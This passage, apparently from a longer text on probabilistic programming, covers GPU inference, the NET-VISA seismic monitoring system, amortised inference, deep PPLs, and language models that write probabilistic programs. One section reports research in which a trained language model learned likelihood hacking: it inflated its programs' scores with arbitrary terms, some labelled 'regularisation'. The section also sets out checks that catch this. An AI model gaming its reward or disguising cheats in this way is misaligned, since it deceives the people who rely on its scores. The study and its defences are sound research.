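Faster hardware doesn't help a chain cross between separate peaks. The gauge that ignored the direction of the shaft's displacement gave the posterior two peaks. Ten shafts with such gauges produce 1,024 peaks, and 100 produce about 10³⁰. A GPU can run a thousand chains from scattered starting points, but if each stays at one peak, they visit at most a thousand. *MC²A* (2025), a paper on designing chips for MCMC, also cautions that more chains do not guarantee faster convergence for every problem.

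### Discrete choices

Before using HMC, a programmer has to sum over the yes-or-no variables. This is easy for one pump or for pumps in a row, but impossible when all 100 pumps affect one another. Researchers are still studying posteriors that mix continuous and discrete variables, and the programme of StanCon (2026), a conference for Stan users, includes a talk on them.

GPUs can help when each discrete variable has few neighbours. Becker and colleagues demonstrate this with the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Given a board with more than a million cells, they looked for an earlier board that could have led to it, allowing a little noise. Cells far enough apart are independent once the others are fixed, so the GPU can update many of them at once. It ran 500 rounds of updates in 2.8 seconds, and the inferred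 board reproduced about 93% of the observed cells. On smaller boards, the GPU was 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary processor at 32 × 32 cells and 17 times as fast at 512 × 512.

This shows that the engine can quickly find a fairly good explanation, but not that it gives competing explanations the right probabilities, which a decision would require. Updating every cell at once would be faster still, but according to *MC²A*, such shortcuts may invalidate the guarantee that the chain converges.

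### Variables that change between runs

In BLOG's urn model, the number of balls is unknown, so different runs have different variables. GPUs and their libraries, however, work best on arrays of a fixed size. In GenJAX, the programmer must fix the length of every loop before the program runs, because traces of varying size violate JAX's requirements, as Becker and colleagues found. They note that Stan also restricts its models to fixed control flow.

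*Parallelizable Feynman-Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2026) presents a version of SMC that runs such programs on parallel hardware. When candidates take different branches, the software uses masks to select the result that applies to each. This keeps the operations uniform but can waste computation. For example, if an array has room for 100 balls and the urn holds six on average, a program that processes every slot does an average of 94% of its work on empty slots.

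Capping the urn at 100 balls to fit such an array also adds an assumption about the urn. A reader should check it like any other assumption, even if the author chose the cap only for speed.

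## Large systems, and what neural components do to readability

NET-VISA monitors earthquakes, and because the number in a day isn't known in advance, it has the same problem as BLOG's urn with its unknown number of balls. Since July 2017 it has produced lists of seismic events for the International Data Centre in Vienna, which looks for signs of secret nuclear tests. The program combines a readable model with a custom search procedure. Other large systems rely on neural networks, and the effect on readability depends on whether the network only proposes answers or is part of the model.

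### A model of earthquakes and explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of seismic stations. Software at each station records an "arrival" whenever the ground shakes much more than it did shortly before. Another program then has to work out which arrivals came from the same event. According to Arora, Russell and Sudderth's *NET-VISA* (2013), this is hard because thousands of arrivals come in each day, as many as 90% of them are false, and nobody knows exactly how fast waves travel through every part of the Earth. The CTBTO's established program, Global Association (GA), missed nearly a third of the relevant events, and about half of those it reported were spurious. Analysts corrected its lists by hand.

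NET-VISA's model describes how events cause arrivals. In simplified form, part of it looks like this:

```
n = sample(poisson(0.00127 * seconds))            # number of events
for each event e in 1..n:
    start[e]     = sample(uniform(0, seconds))
    place[e]     = sample(anywhere if sample(flip(0.001)) else near_past_events)
    depth[e]     = sample(uniform(0, 700))        # km
    magnitude[e] = 2 + sample(exponential(log(10)))
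    for each station s and wave type w:
        if sample(flip(p_detect(e, s, w))):
            arrival[e,s,w] = start[e] + travel_time(e, s, w) + sample(laplace(...))
```

The rate in the first line comes to 4.6 events an hour. In the magnitude line, each additional unit makes events ten times rarer. A station that detects nothing counts as evidence against a nearby event. Older methods typically ignored this evidence.

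A treaty inspector would probably examine the `place` line most closely, because a country might test a bomb where no earthquake has ever occurred. The model allows for this by drawing an event's location uniformly from the whole Earth with probability 0.001. An event's log probability is therefore at most 6.9 lower than it would be under a uniform prior, and one well-matched arrival can add more than that. For North Korea's test of February 2013, the location term was −12.7, but the event's total log score was still 821.5.

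Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that the system began as a PPL model that "took only a few minutes to write" and may create hundreds of thousands of random variables when it runs. A rough count is consistent with the second claim. With 14 wave types and about 120 stations, each event has 1,680 yes-or-no detection variables, so the roughly 110 events in a day have about 185,000.

The few minutes are enough only for a sketch. In *The Future of AI*, a set of course slides from 2021, Russell fits the model into 14 statements, but these leave out a problem that Arora and colleagues had to solve. The shaking from one wave has several peaks, and station software often records the later ones as new arrivals. These make up as many as half of all arrivals, and a model that didn't account for them would infer events that never happened. The statements also call functions such as the travel-time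 model, which is based on decades of seismology, and the detection probabilities, which the team fitted to months of analysts' lists. Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, date the project to a workshop in March 2009. Analysts began to use its results systematically in January 2018, after the developers had added underwater sound and infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), built an interface for the analysts, and tested the system on a full year of data.

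### A search for one explanation

*Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, a Berkeley thesis on the system, classes its model as "open universe", the kind for which BLOG was designed. But NET-VISA does not use a general-purpose engine. It searches for the single most probable set of events in small moves:

1. Treat every new arrival as noise.
2. Take each arrival in turn, assume that it is the fastest type of wave from an event at the surface, and calculate where that event would have been. Try events around that point and keep the best.
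3. Reassign arrivals to whichever event explains them best, and try 100 random changes to each event's place, depth, time and magnitude.
4. Delete any event that is less probable than the alternative explanation of its arrivals as noise.

The search repeats the third move up to 1,000 times before it advances to the next stretch of data. Arora and colleagues found this search faster and more accurate than simple MCMC. A week of data took 4.5 days on one processor core. Six cores can keep up with normal activity, but the aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan needed 160 cores.

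The result is one explanation with no posterior around it, which the developers admit is "not fully Bayesian in spirit". One of their examples shows both what remains readable and what this choice hides. Three stations detected an event north-east of New Zealand, and NET-VISA placed it about two degrees from where the analysts did. On the logarithmic scale, its version scored 16.0 and the analysts' 13.3, so the model considers it about 15 times as probable. The published figures allow a reader to split the difference into parts:

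| Part of the model | Advantage of NET-VISA's version |
|---|---|
| More earthquakes have occurred near its location | 1.0 |
| Its magnitude is lower, and small events are commoner | 0.5 |
| The three arrivals fit slightly better | 0.3 |
| The silence of the other stations is less surprising | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.7 |

A seismologist can dispute any of these rows. But a map of the scores has several separate peaks, and the analysts' location is near a different peak from the best explanation. A user who receives only the best explanation would not know about the other peaks.

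### How many events it misses

Arora and colleagues tested both systems on a week of data that they had kept out of training, and later tests covered longer periods:

| Reference list | NET-VISA found | GA found |
|---|---|---|
| 832 events in the analysts' list for one week | 88.5% | 69.7% |
| 292 events in 2013 with independently established locations | 46% | 34% |
| Events the analysts confirmed, July 2018 to July 2019 | 86% | 70% |

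In the first test, NET-VISA missed 11.5% of events and GA missed 30.3%, and NET-VISA did not produce more false events. GA was at a disadvantage because its rules did not allow some auxiliary stations to start a new event. But the analysts build their list by correcting GA's output, which should favour GA. The list is also incomplete. Of 132 events in the continental United States that a denser network had recorded, the list contained 3% and NET-VISA found 14%.

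The second row, from Le Bras and colleagues, is stronger evidence because neither system nor the analysts produced the reference list. NET-VISA finds more events but locates them less accurately. For the 93 events that appeared in all three lists, its locations were off by an average of 90 km, compared with 75 km for GA and 19 km for the analysts.

It also did slightly worse than GA on very deep earthquakes, finding 17 of the 31 below 400 km, while GA found 20. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the cause may be the `depth` line, which treats every depth down to 700 km as equally likely everywhere. Deep earthquakes occur only in certain regions, and Arora and colleagues name this assumption as a disadvantage. A reader can therefore trace a possible failure to one line and propose a replacement.

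### Nine years beside the old system

CTBTO documents describe a more limited role for NET-VISA than Russell's slides do, which call it the operational system for the treaty as of 1 January. In 2019, Le Bras and colleagues listed the full replacement of GA as a next step. In 2023, CTBTO staff and the developers were still reporting on progress "toward the operational use" of the system (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023), *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*).

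The most recent source is a September 2025 poster, *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, in which Ali and Alamneh report that analysts add about 17% of the events in the final bulletin after the automatic processing has missed them. One of the tools the analysts use to find these events is NET-VISA, through a button that suggests likely missed events. Ali and Alamneh recommend building NET-VISA into the automatic processing, which implies that GA, or at least a system without NET-VISA, still produced the standard list.

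The delay seems to have little to do with accuracy. NET-VISA relearns its priors from the analysts' lists every week, and experts feared that a training error could interrupt operations, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025). The developers therefore tried priors learned once from about ten years of data. With these, the system found 78% of the analysts' events in a test of about eight weeks, up from 77%. Fixed priors should also help inspectors, because weekly retraining replaces the numbers they have just checked. But a ten-year average will be slow to reflect a change in a station's equipment.

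NET-VISA relies on the station software to detect arrivals, so it cannot recover a signal that the software missed. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) presents a successor, SIGVISA, that works directly from the recorded ground movement. Its latent variables still represent physical quantities such as a wave's arrival time and amplitude, so the model can include much more of the raw data and stay interpretable.

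### Networks that propose answers

The developers of NET-VISA wrote their search by hand. Amortised inference trains a neural network to do similar work. For the pump, it would go like this:

1. Run the program forwards many times and record the hidden values and readings of each run.
2. Train a network to predict the hidden values from the readings, rewarding it for giving high probability to the values that actually occurred.
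3. When real readings arrive, draw possible histories from the network's prediction.
4. Weight each history by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability with which the network proposed it.

The training is expensive, but its cost is spread over all the later cases, hence the name. Suppose the network is mediocre and, for a pump with both readings, proposes a faulty bearing with probability 0.60 instead of 0.71:

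| History | Network's proposal | Prior × likelihood | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, sensor working | 0.50 | 0.01264 | 0.025 | 0.69 |
| Faulty, sensor broken | 0.10 | 0.00035 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Sound, sensor broken | 0.20 | 0.00245 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| Sound, sensor working | 0.20 | 0.00279 | 0.014 | 0.15 |

The weights bring the probability of a fault back to 0.71, and 1,000 draws contain about as much information as 850 from the true posterior. As with a handwritten proposal, an inspector has to check that the proposal covers every possible history and that a few large weights don't dominate the total, but doesn't have to understand the network.

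This protection disappears if the software skips the fourth step. Many amortised systems do, either for speed or because the simulator can produce data but cannot calculate how probable they were. The network's 0.60 would then be the final answer. Whether the software skips this step matters a great deal to a person affected by the decision, but the model's code does not show it.

The largest demonstration of the weighted version comes from particle physics. Baydin and colleagues (2019), in *Etalumis*, started with Sherpa, an existing simulator of particle collisions with nearly a million lines of C++. Rewriting it in a PPL was infeasible, so they redirected its requests for random numbers to an outside controller, much like the arrangement van de Meent and colleagues describe, and left the physics code unchanged. They encountered about 25,000 latent variables in their example, the decay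 of a particle called the tau lepton. They trained the proposal network on 1,024 nodes of a supercomputer, with 32 cores each. Once trained, it cut inference from days to about half an hour, and its results closely matched those of a long MCMC run.

A physicist can read the important parts of each trace, such as the tau's momentum and how it decayed. But nobody would check a posterior by reading a million lines of C++. People trust Sherpa because physicists have compared its output with experiments for years, and that trust does not depend on readable code.

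### Perceiving scenes

Computer vision is a harder test, because a camera image has no obvious named parts. *Picture* (Kulkarni et al., 2015) presents short programs that generate a three-dimensional face, body or object, draw it, and compare the drawing with a photograph. Inference works backwards from the photograph to the shape, pose and lighting. The results were competitive with systems engineered for each task.

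Gothoskar and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach in *3DP3*, which infers the positions of household objects from depth images. The latent variables include a scene graph that records which object rests on which. The program starts from a neural network's estimates and revises them by checking whether the whole scene would produce the observed depths. This can correct errors such as a bowl that seems to float above a table. The system was more accurate than the neural networks it was compared with, and an engineer can read the reason for a correction from the scene graph.

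*Picture* also lets users make a neural network part of the likelihood. Comparing images pixel by pixel is fragile, so the network can reduce the drawing and the photograph to lists of features, and the program compares those instead. The shape and pose still have plain meanings, but a person can no longer say in plain terms what counts as a good match.

### Networks inside the model

Weights correct a proposal by comparing it with the model, so they cannot fix errors in the model itself. Suppose the pump's owner replaces the line for `p_hot` with a network that predicts the chance of a high temperature from the bearing's condition, the load and the pump's age. For the operator's pump, the network correctly returns 0.7 if the bearing is faulty but returns 0.4 instead of 0.1 if it is sound. The probability of a fault falls from 0.71 to 0.38, just under the threshold, and the program recommends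 running the pump. Every engine will return 0.38, and simulation-based calibration will pass because it generates its test cases with the same network. The owner could find the error only by comparing the network's predictions with data from real pumps.

Languages that make such mixtures easy are called deep PPLs. Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel (2018), in *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages*, compare two of them, Edward and Pyro. One of their examples is a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to describe each image with a few numbers. In slightly simplified Pyro, it needs only a few lines besides the two networks:

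```
def model(x):                          # x: 784 black-or-white pixels
    z = pyro.sample("z", Normal(zeros(4), ones(4)))
    p = decoder(z)                     # a neural network
    pyro.sample("x", Bernoulli(p), obs=x)

def guide(x):
    mean, sd = encoder(x)              # another neural network
    pyro.sample("z", Normal(mean, sd))
```

The model draws four numbers, z, from a standard normal distribution. The decoder turns them into 784 probabilities, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, and the last line of the model conditions on the actual image. In the guide, the encoder takes an image and outputs likely values of z. Training adjusts both networks together until the decoder can reproduce the images from the encoder's values.

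So this short program contains both kinds of network. The encoder only generates proposals, and anyone who doubts them can apply importance weights. The decoder is the model's entire account of why digits look as they do, and there is no other model to correct it.

A reader who knows Pyro could explain every line of the code but could not learn from it what the four numbers mean. One might control the slant of the digit, or a mixture of slant and thickness. The images don't determine this either. In a simpler version with two numbers, each z can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper. The prior is a round cloud of points, so turning the sheet by 30 degrees leaves the cloud unchanged. The decoder begins by multiplying z by a table of weights, and a different table would exactly undo the turn, so the two versions of the model give every possible image the same probability. If slant is a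 single number in one version, it is a mixture of both numbers in the other. The guide's form, simplified for computational convenience, may make training favour one version, but for reasons unrelated to slant.

In the pump program, exchanging the names `fault` and `broken` would change the predictions, because only a fault heats the pump. The names have meaning because the rest of the program restricts what each variable can do. `z[0]` has no such restrictions, so renaming it `slant` would mislead later readers, even though the outputs would stay the same.

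Baudart and colleagues conclude that the parameters of a deep network are "just as opaque with as without probabilistic programming". They see some hope in models that separate the meaningful part of the description from the rest. For example, a programmer could add a variable `digit` with ten possible values and label some of the images with the correct digit. Those labels would make `digit` represent the written digit, while z would still represent everything else about the handwriting.

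### Making the weights uncertain

A deep PPL can also treat the weights of a network as latent variables. In another of their examples, Baudart and colleagues write a classifier for handwritten digits with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Four lines of code give every weight a standard normal prior, which creates 814,090 latent variables. The classifier can then report how uncertain it is. This is useful because an ordinary network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when an image is unlike any in its training data. But although the prior is explicit, nobody is in a position to dispute it, because no expert on handwriting could say whether a standard normal distribution is reasonable for weight number 500,000.

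The posterior over so many weights also takes a huge amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image-recognition networks using 512 of Google's specialised AI chips. A single draw could require tens of thousands of passes through all the training images, whereas ordinary training needs perhaps a few hundred in total. They intended this as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not for everyday use.

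The resulting predictions were more accurate than those of ordinary training. But on images corrupted by noise or blur, the networks that took so much computation to sample did surprisingly badly, often worse than ordinary ones. The cause may be a misspecified model. The pump's owner could fix that problem by adding the weather to the model, but with 814,090 unnamed weights, it is much harder to work out which assumption failed.

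### Whether readability costs accuracy

NET-VISA's results are encouraging but do not answer this question, because GA is a collection of hand-tuned rules, not a strong black box. Medicine offers a better comparison. *Can “Transparent” AI Eliminate Bias?*, a short news item in ADMIN Magazine, reports that scientists at Mederrata Research and Sound Prediction built multilevel Bayesian models that imitate some properties of conventional AI. It says these models "compared favorably" with the alternatives but gives no figures.

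Chang and colleagues (2022) used Medicare claims to predict which patients would die or return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained the model on about 1.2 million hospital stays and tested it on about 400,000 from a later year. The model is a regression whose coefficients can differ between groups of patients, so it can fit nonlinear relationships roughly as a neural network does. Given one patient who died or returned and one who did not, it assigned the first a higher risk about 75% of the time. That was competitive with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and with a Bayesian neural network.

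This fits Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy on structured data with meaningful features. But it is one comparison, and the team that ran it had developed the readable model and had good reason to tune it well. A regression with thousands of group-specific coefficients is readable in the sense that each number has a definition. A doctor could look up the coefficients behind one patient's risk but could not keep the whole model in mind.

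Nobody has shown that a program without neural components can match a large network on raw images and sound. Baudart and colleagues name automatically learned features as deep learning's main advantage, but those features are also the part that is hard to explain. *3DP3* suggests a compromise, in which a network handles the pixels and a readable program checks whether the network's suggestions make sense together. This works for objects on a table because people know how to describe them. How much accuracy a readable program loses therefore seems to depend mostly on how much of the process people can already describe.

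### Use in industry

Tolpin (2019), in *Deployable Probabilistic Programming*, contrasts the growing number of probabilistic programming languages (PPLs) with a "scarcity of success stories about production use". Wikipedia listed 45 PPLs, and about half of the 18 presented at a developers' meeting the year before were not among them. He attributes the scarcity to ordinary software engineering problems. Companies often have to write a simulator twice, once in the PPL for inference and once in the main system's language for predictions. The PPL may not be able to read the company's data directly, and every additional language or library makes the system harder to install and maintain.

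His remedy is Infergo, which lets programmers write models in Go, a common language for server software. His own company used it in production. The design makes Infergo easier for engineers to install, but its models are harder for an outside inspector to read. In his basic example, which infers the mean and spread of a set of measurements, the model receives its latent variables as a plain list of numbers. The second number is the logarithm of the spread, because that form is easier for the algorithm to handle. The model returns a single number for how well those values fit, so the prior and the likelihood are terms in a sum, without the separate `sample` and `observe` statements of other PPLs.

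Tolpin was promoting his own tool, and he overlooked some successes. Facebook's forecasting tool Prophet had been fitting its models with Stan since 2017. The company, now called Meta, later released its own PPL, Bean Machine. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s Bean Machine* called it a "hot topic" while it was still in beta, and repeated Meta's claims that it would make predictions easier to interpret and show how uncertain they were. In November 2022, Meta laid off the team that had built it, as Eric Lippert, one of its engineers, recounted on his blog. The layoffs were part of much larger cuts across the company, so they are weak evidence about whether the technology worked. But anyone who relies on such a system runs the risk that a decision program may remain in use long after the people who maintained its inference engine have left.

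Probabilistic programming languages are still being actively developed, with new Stan releases and GenJAX both appearing in 2026. The clearest examples of their use in business are products that contain a probabilistic program but don't require customers to write one. Google's Meridian, released in 2025, estimates how much each form of advertising contributes to a company's sales, and runs on TensorFlow Probability, Google's library for probabilistic models. Customers can set their own priors for the return on each form of advertising, so they can dispute the most important assumptions without reading the code. They still have to read the program to question the rest of the model, which Google's engineers wrote.

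## Language models and probabilistic programs

Most people who could benefit from a probabilistic program can't write one. A plant engineer may know how bearings fail but still need a statistician to turn that knowledge into code. Language models can write code from a description in plain English, and researchers have combined them with PPLs in two ways. In one, the language model writes the probabilistic program and an inference engine runs it. In the other, a probabilistic program restricts the text the language model produces or takes over the reasoning that leads to a decision.

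### From a sentence to a probability

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, let a language model write part of a program about a tug-of-war tournament. They wrote the general model themselves, in Church. Each player has a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1 that sets how likely the player is to slack off in a match. A question about the tournament then goes through four steps:

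1. A prompt gives Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, the whole Church program and a few English sentences with their translations into Church.
2. The user types in what happened, for example that Lio and Alex could not beat Josh even as a team. Codex translates this into a line that conditions the program on the result.
3. The user asks whether a newcomer called Gabe would beat Josh, and Codex translates the question into a query.
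4. Church simulates tournaments, keeps 1,000 that agree with all the reported results, and counts how often Gabe wins.

The answer is 23.90%. With 1,000 simulations the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the decimals are not meaningful, but a reader can trace the figure back to the written model and the reported results. The reader can also see that the translation lost some information, because the words "even as a team" suggest that Lio and Alex worked well together, while the code contains only the result.

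Codex also had to turn vague words into numbers. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9, and "several" as at least three. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are arbitrary, though they find Codex's choices reasonable. The choices affect the answers. In this model, 31% of players have a strength above 60, and they average about 73. If Codex had set the threshold at 70, only 16% would count as pretty strong, and they would average about 80.

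The 2023 paper consists of worked examples like this one and does not measure how often the translations are right.

### A new program for every question

Two years later, a team that included several of the same researchers had the language model write the whole program. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked whether people reason about unfamiliar situations by building a small mental model for each one. They built a system that writes such models as code and compared its answers with people's.

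In one story, Kay wins the first tug-of-war match but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits her from then on. The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, first translates the story into code that calls functions that are not yet defined, such as `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match`. It then writes out relevant background knowledge in English, for example that such injuries are rare and make an athlete pull less hard in later matches, along with a list of which variables depend on which. It writes eight versions of this background and, when prompted again, scores them so that the system can keep the best. Finally, it writes a complete program in WebPPL, a relative of Church, that defines all the missing functions. The system accepts the first program that runs and returns an answer, and uses rejection sampling to estimate the posterior.

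In the finished program, an athlete pulls a shoulder muscle in 5% of matches and the injury reduces pulling strength to 70%, but neither number appears in the story.

The experiments used 45 such stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story had eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and the results of future matches.

| Experiment | What the stories contained | People who answered |
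|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every causal relationship, spelled out | 78 |
| 2 | The names of the variables, but not how they interact | 80 |
| 3 | As in 2, plus a new detail that another participant had made up, such as an energy drink | 20 |

The system wrote ten programs for each story. The baselines were the same language model answering directly, the same model reasoning in words first, and, in the first two experiments, programs that the researchers had written by hand. The synthesized programs generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They matched people better than the language model alone did in canoe racing, and about equally well in biathlon. Their advantage was greatest in the third experiment, which had no handwritten baseline because those programs lacked variables for the new details. The language model alone tended to adjust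 its ratings too much after surprising results. When an athlete with a good record lost once, it sometimes rated the usual loser as the stronger of the two.

These results measure agreement with people, which is what a cognitive scientist wants, but they can't measure accuracy because the stories have no correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B is also an old model. Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to be better both at answering directly and at writing programs, but did not know which would improve more.

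### What a reader can check

Anyone who can read WebPPL can find and dispute the 0.05 and the 0.7 in Kay's program, and anyone with another inference engine can check that the posterior follows from the program. These benefits, which a handwritten program also offers, don't depend on trusting the language model.

The program does not show why the language model wrote 0.7 instead of 0.5, or why it included injuries but not a wet rope. The English background text is only a partial explanation. It influences the code because the prompt for the program includes it, but the language model also generated that text, and nobody can see why it contains one consideration and not another. If a person had written the pump program, the operator could ask where the 2% fault rate came from and receive a maintenance record. A language model would answer the same question with an explanation produced afterwards,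 which would have the weaknesses that Rudin describes.

Sometimes it doesn't matter who wrote a number, because it can be checked against records. The technician can compare the 2% with the pump records, but there are no records of how much a sore shoulder weakens Kay.

### Reasonable-looking mistakes

The published programs from the 2025 experiments contain several assumptions that someone reading quickly would probably accept. In one story, Quinn is new to canoe racing. The background text states that an inexperienced racer puts in less effort and is "probably less strong". The code defines `inexperienced_canoe_racer` as someone whose effort and strength are both below a threshold, so once the program conditions on Quinn's inexperience, Quinn is certain to be weak and making little effort. The program can't represent a champion rower trying a canoe for the first time, and despite the function's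 name, no variable represents experience.

Kay's program has a subtler problem, which a reviewer who relied on the comments would miss. According to one comment, an injury in any previous match reduces an athlete's strength, but the line below it calls a helper function named `any_previous_time_inclusive`. If the name is accurate, the function also counts the current match, so the program treats Kay as injured throughout the match she won. Winning at 70% of her strength would make her look stronger than she is.

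Wong and colleagues found other errors when they inspected the code by hand. For example, the program sometimes did not compute a canoe team's speed as the average of its members' speeds, even when the background text defined it that way. A program that used the total instead would pick the same winner when both teams had two members, as in the first two experiments. But if one rower of speed 60 raced two of speed 50, the average would favour the single rower and the total would favour the pair. A program can therefore pass every test on the available data and still fail on a new kind of case.

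The language model also invented relationships. In one canoe program, a strong athlete makes little effort in 5% of races, an average one in 20% and a weak one in 80%, although nothing in the story links effort to strength. Consider an athlete who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and suppose for simplicity that weak athletes always lose and strong ones lose only when they make little effort. If strong athletes made little effort in 20% of races, the probability that she is strong would be 0.17 after one loss. With the invented rate of 5%, it is only 0.05, so one loss counts much more heavily against her.

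Omissions are harder to notice, as with the weather in the pump program. One participant wrote that Kay had slept badly and could barely stay awake during the race. Wong and colleagues print two translations of this, one that includes both facts and one that includes only the poor sleep. The programs also often failed to make an injury affect later matches until the researchers supplied a library of functions for the order of events.

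### Comparing programs with data

The stories contain too little data to show which program is right, but scientific datasets are often large enough. A system can then propose many programs, score each by how well it predicts held-out data, and keep the best. This method suits automated science, which has assigned probabilities to hypotheses since before language models existed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot laboratory that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities. A PPL could give such a system a single language for theories from different fields.

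Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) brought language models into this cycle in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*. According to *RefineStat* (2025), their method uses two copies of GPT-4, one to propose a program and the other to refine it. *RefineStat* reports comparable performance from a single small language model. Its software constrains the model to write valid code, runs the standard checks on the inference, and has the model rewrite the priors or the likelihood when the checks fail. The paper cautions that language models often write flawed programs without such help, partly because PPLs such as PyMC change quickly. In related research such as *PoE-World* (2025), language models write programs that predict how an environment will change from one step to the next, so that an AI system can plan.

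Scoring programs on data can catch mistakes that a reader misses, such as the pump program's omission of weather. But scoring only ranks the programs supplied, so it can't correct that omission unless at least one of them includes weather.

### Programs that inflate their own scores

The score may also be unreliable, because the program computes it. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write programs with high scores, and it soon learned to write programs that inflate their own scores.

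The score is the logarithm of the probability that a program assigns to the data. For an alarm together with a high temperature, the pump program's score is log(0.018), or −4.0. With yes-or-no data, a score computed only from this probability can't be above zero, because no probability is above 1. But most PPLs let a program's author add an arbitrary amount to the score. PyMC's command for this is `Potential`, which statisticians use for custom priors, among other things. A line that adds 5 would raise the pump program's score to 1.0 without improving any prediction.

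Karwowski and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the results of three coin flips and asked for a PyMC program to explain them. The training rewarded each program's score. They ran the training twice, for 29 and 28 rounds of 800 programs each. By the fifth round of each run, one of the eight programs they checked contained a cheat. Over the full runs, 4.6% and 3.6% of the valid programs contained a `Potential`, whereas untrained language models wrote programs with any such cheat less than 1% of the time. The instructions had listed `Potential` among the permitted commands, which probably made it easier to find. Only 64 and 42 of the programs with a `Potential` scored above zero, but some reached the cap of 20 that the researchers had placed on the reward.

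Some of these programs used the names of standard techniques. One added a term labelled "regularisation", which normally means discouraging extreme estimates. The term becomes enormous when the coin's bias is close to 0.5, so it raises the score and also makes the program assign nearly all the probability to a fair coin, regardless of the flips. A reviewer who knows that regularisation is good practice might well approve the line.

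Scoring on fresh data doesn't prevent this, since the program adds its bonus to those scores too. A better check is to add up the probabilities of everything that could have happened. For the three coins there are eight possible results, and for the pump there are four:

| Readings | Original program | With 5 added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and high temperature | 0.018 | 2.7 |
| Alarm only | 0.053 | 7.8 |
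| High temperature only | 0.094 | 13.9 |
| Neither | 0.835 | 124.0 |
| Total | 1 | 148.4 |

In an honest program the total is 1. The same test detects the more ordinary mistake of using the same observation twice. If someone accidentally duplicated the pump program's alarm line, the probability of a fault after both readings would rise from 0.71 to 0.90, and the total would fall to 0.92. Nobody can list all the possibilities for large or continuous datasets, so Karwowski and colleagues propose restricting the language instead. A program must use each data point exactly once, in an `observe` statement. It can't add arbitrary amounts to its score or add two probability distributions together without rescaling them. They prove that every program in a small language with these rules has a total of 1.

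They then built versions of these checks for real languages. The one for PyMC rejected all 20 cheating programs they had collected and accepted an honest one, though one honest program is too few to estimate the check's false-alarm rate. The stricter one, for Stan, also rejects some legitimate work. Of 1,163 models published online, 62% satisfied its rules with at most mechanical changes. Many of the rest used "improper" priors, which spread probability evenly over an infinite range and so have no finite total. Karwowski and colleagues estimate that replacing these with very wide ordinary priors, and adding one missing feature to the language, would raise the share to 79.5%.

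A program that passes has a valid score. Among such programs, the one with the best average score on new data is the closest to the real process, by the same Kullback–Leibler measure as before. A program can satisfy every rule and still be far from the real process, as the original pump program is.

King argues that science is well suited to AI because nature, unlike a competitor in business or war, does not try to deceive anyone. This is true of the data in these experiments, but training that rewarded high scores had produced a deceptive program.

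### Averaging over many programs

A system can also keep all the programs and average their answers, so that it doesn't rely on a single program that may be bad. Domke's *Large Language Bayes* (2025) does this, weighting each program by how well it accounts for the data.

Suppose a language model writes ten pump programs, and only one includes the weather. If the only data are the operator's two readings, the nine similar programs together get 82% of the weight, although the readings are about twice as probable under the tenth. The average probability of a fault is 0.65, so the operator stops the pump, which is the wrong decision if the tenth program is right. With so little data, the average depends mostly on how often the language model includes an idea in its programs, rather than on how likely the idea is to be true. With the records of 1,000 pumps, the tenth program would get nearly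 all the weight.

Averaging therefore works best with plenty of data and programs that really differ. The 2025 experiments suggest that synthesized programs may not differ enough. People's answers about canoe racing changed noticeably when the researchers stopped spelling out the causal relationships, presumably because people filled the gaps in different ways, but the synthesized programs gave nearly the same answers in both experiments. Wong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the programs, which also tended to copy the examples in the prompt.

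An average is also harder to inspect. A person affected by the decision would have to challenge ten programs instead of one, and might succeed on several without changing the result.

### More code than anyone reads

Human review is the obvious safeguard. It is practical for a program that a plant will use for years, but much less practical for a system that writes a new program for every question. The 45 sports stories required 450 programs, each of which answered only eight questions. At ten minutes per program, one reviewer would need 75 hours to read them. A single round of training in the likelihood-hacking experiment produced 800 programs.

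Reviewers can reduce their work by checking the parts that programs share only once, such as the library for the order of events. Software can do the mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities add up to 1, and reviewers can read only the programs whose answers are close to a decision threshold. Predictive checks can also cover a whole class of programs at once, if a reviewer chooses the statistics to compare.

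Some teams use another language model to review the programs. Karwowski and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 on 9,203 programs. It classified 9,198 as honest and five as cheating, including one with a bonus labelled "data_structure". They did not check how many cheating programs it missed. This kind of review also brings back the original problem that an inspector would have to trust a judgment nobody can trace.

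### Steering a language model with a program

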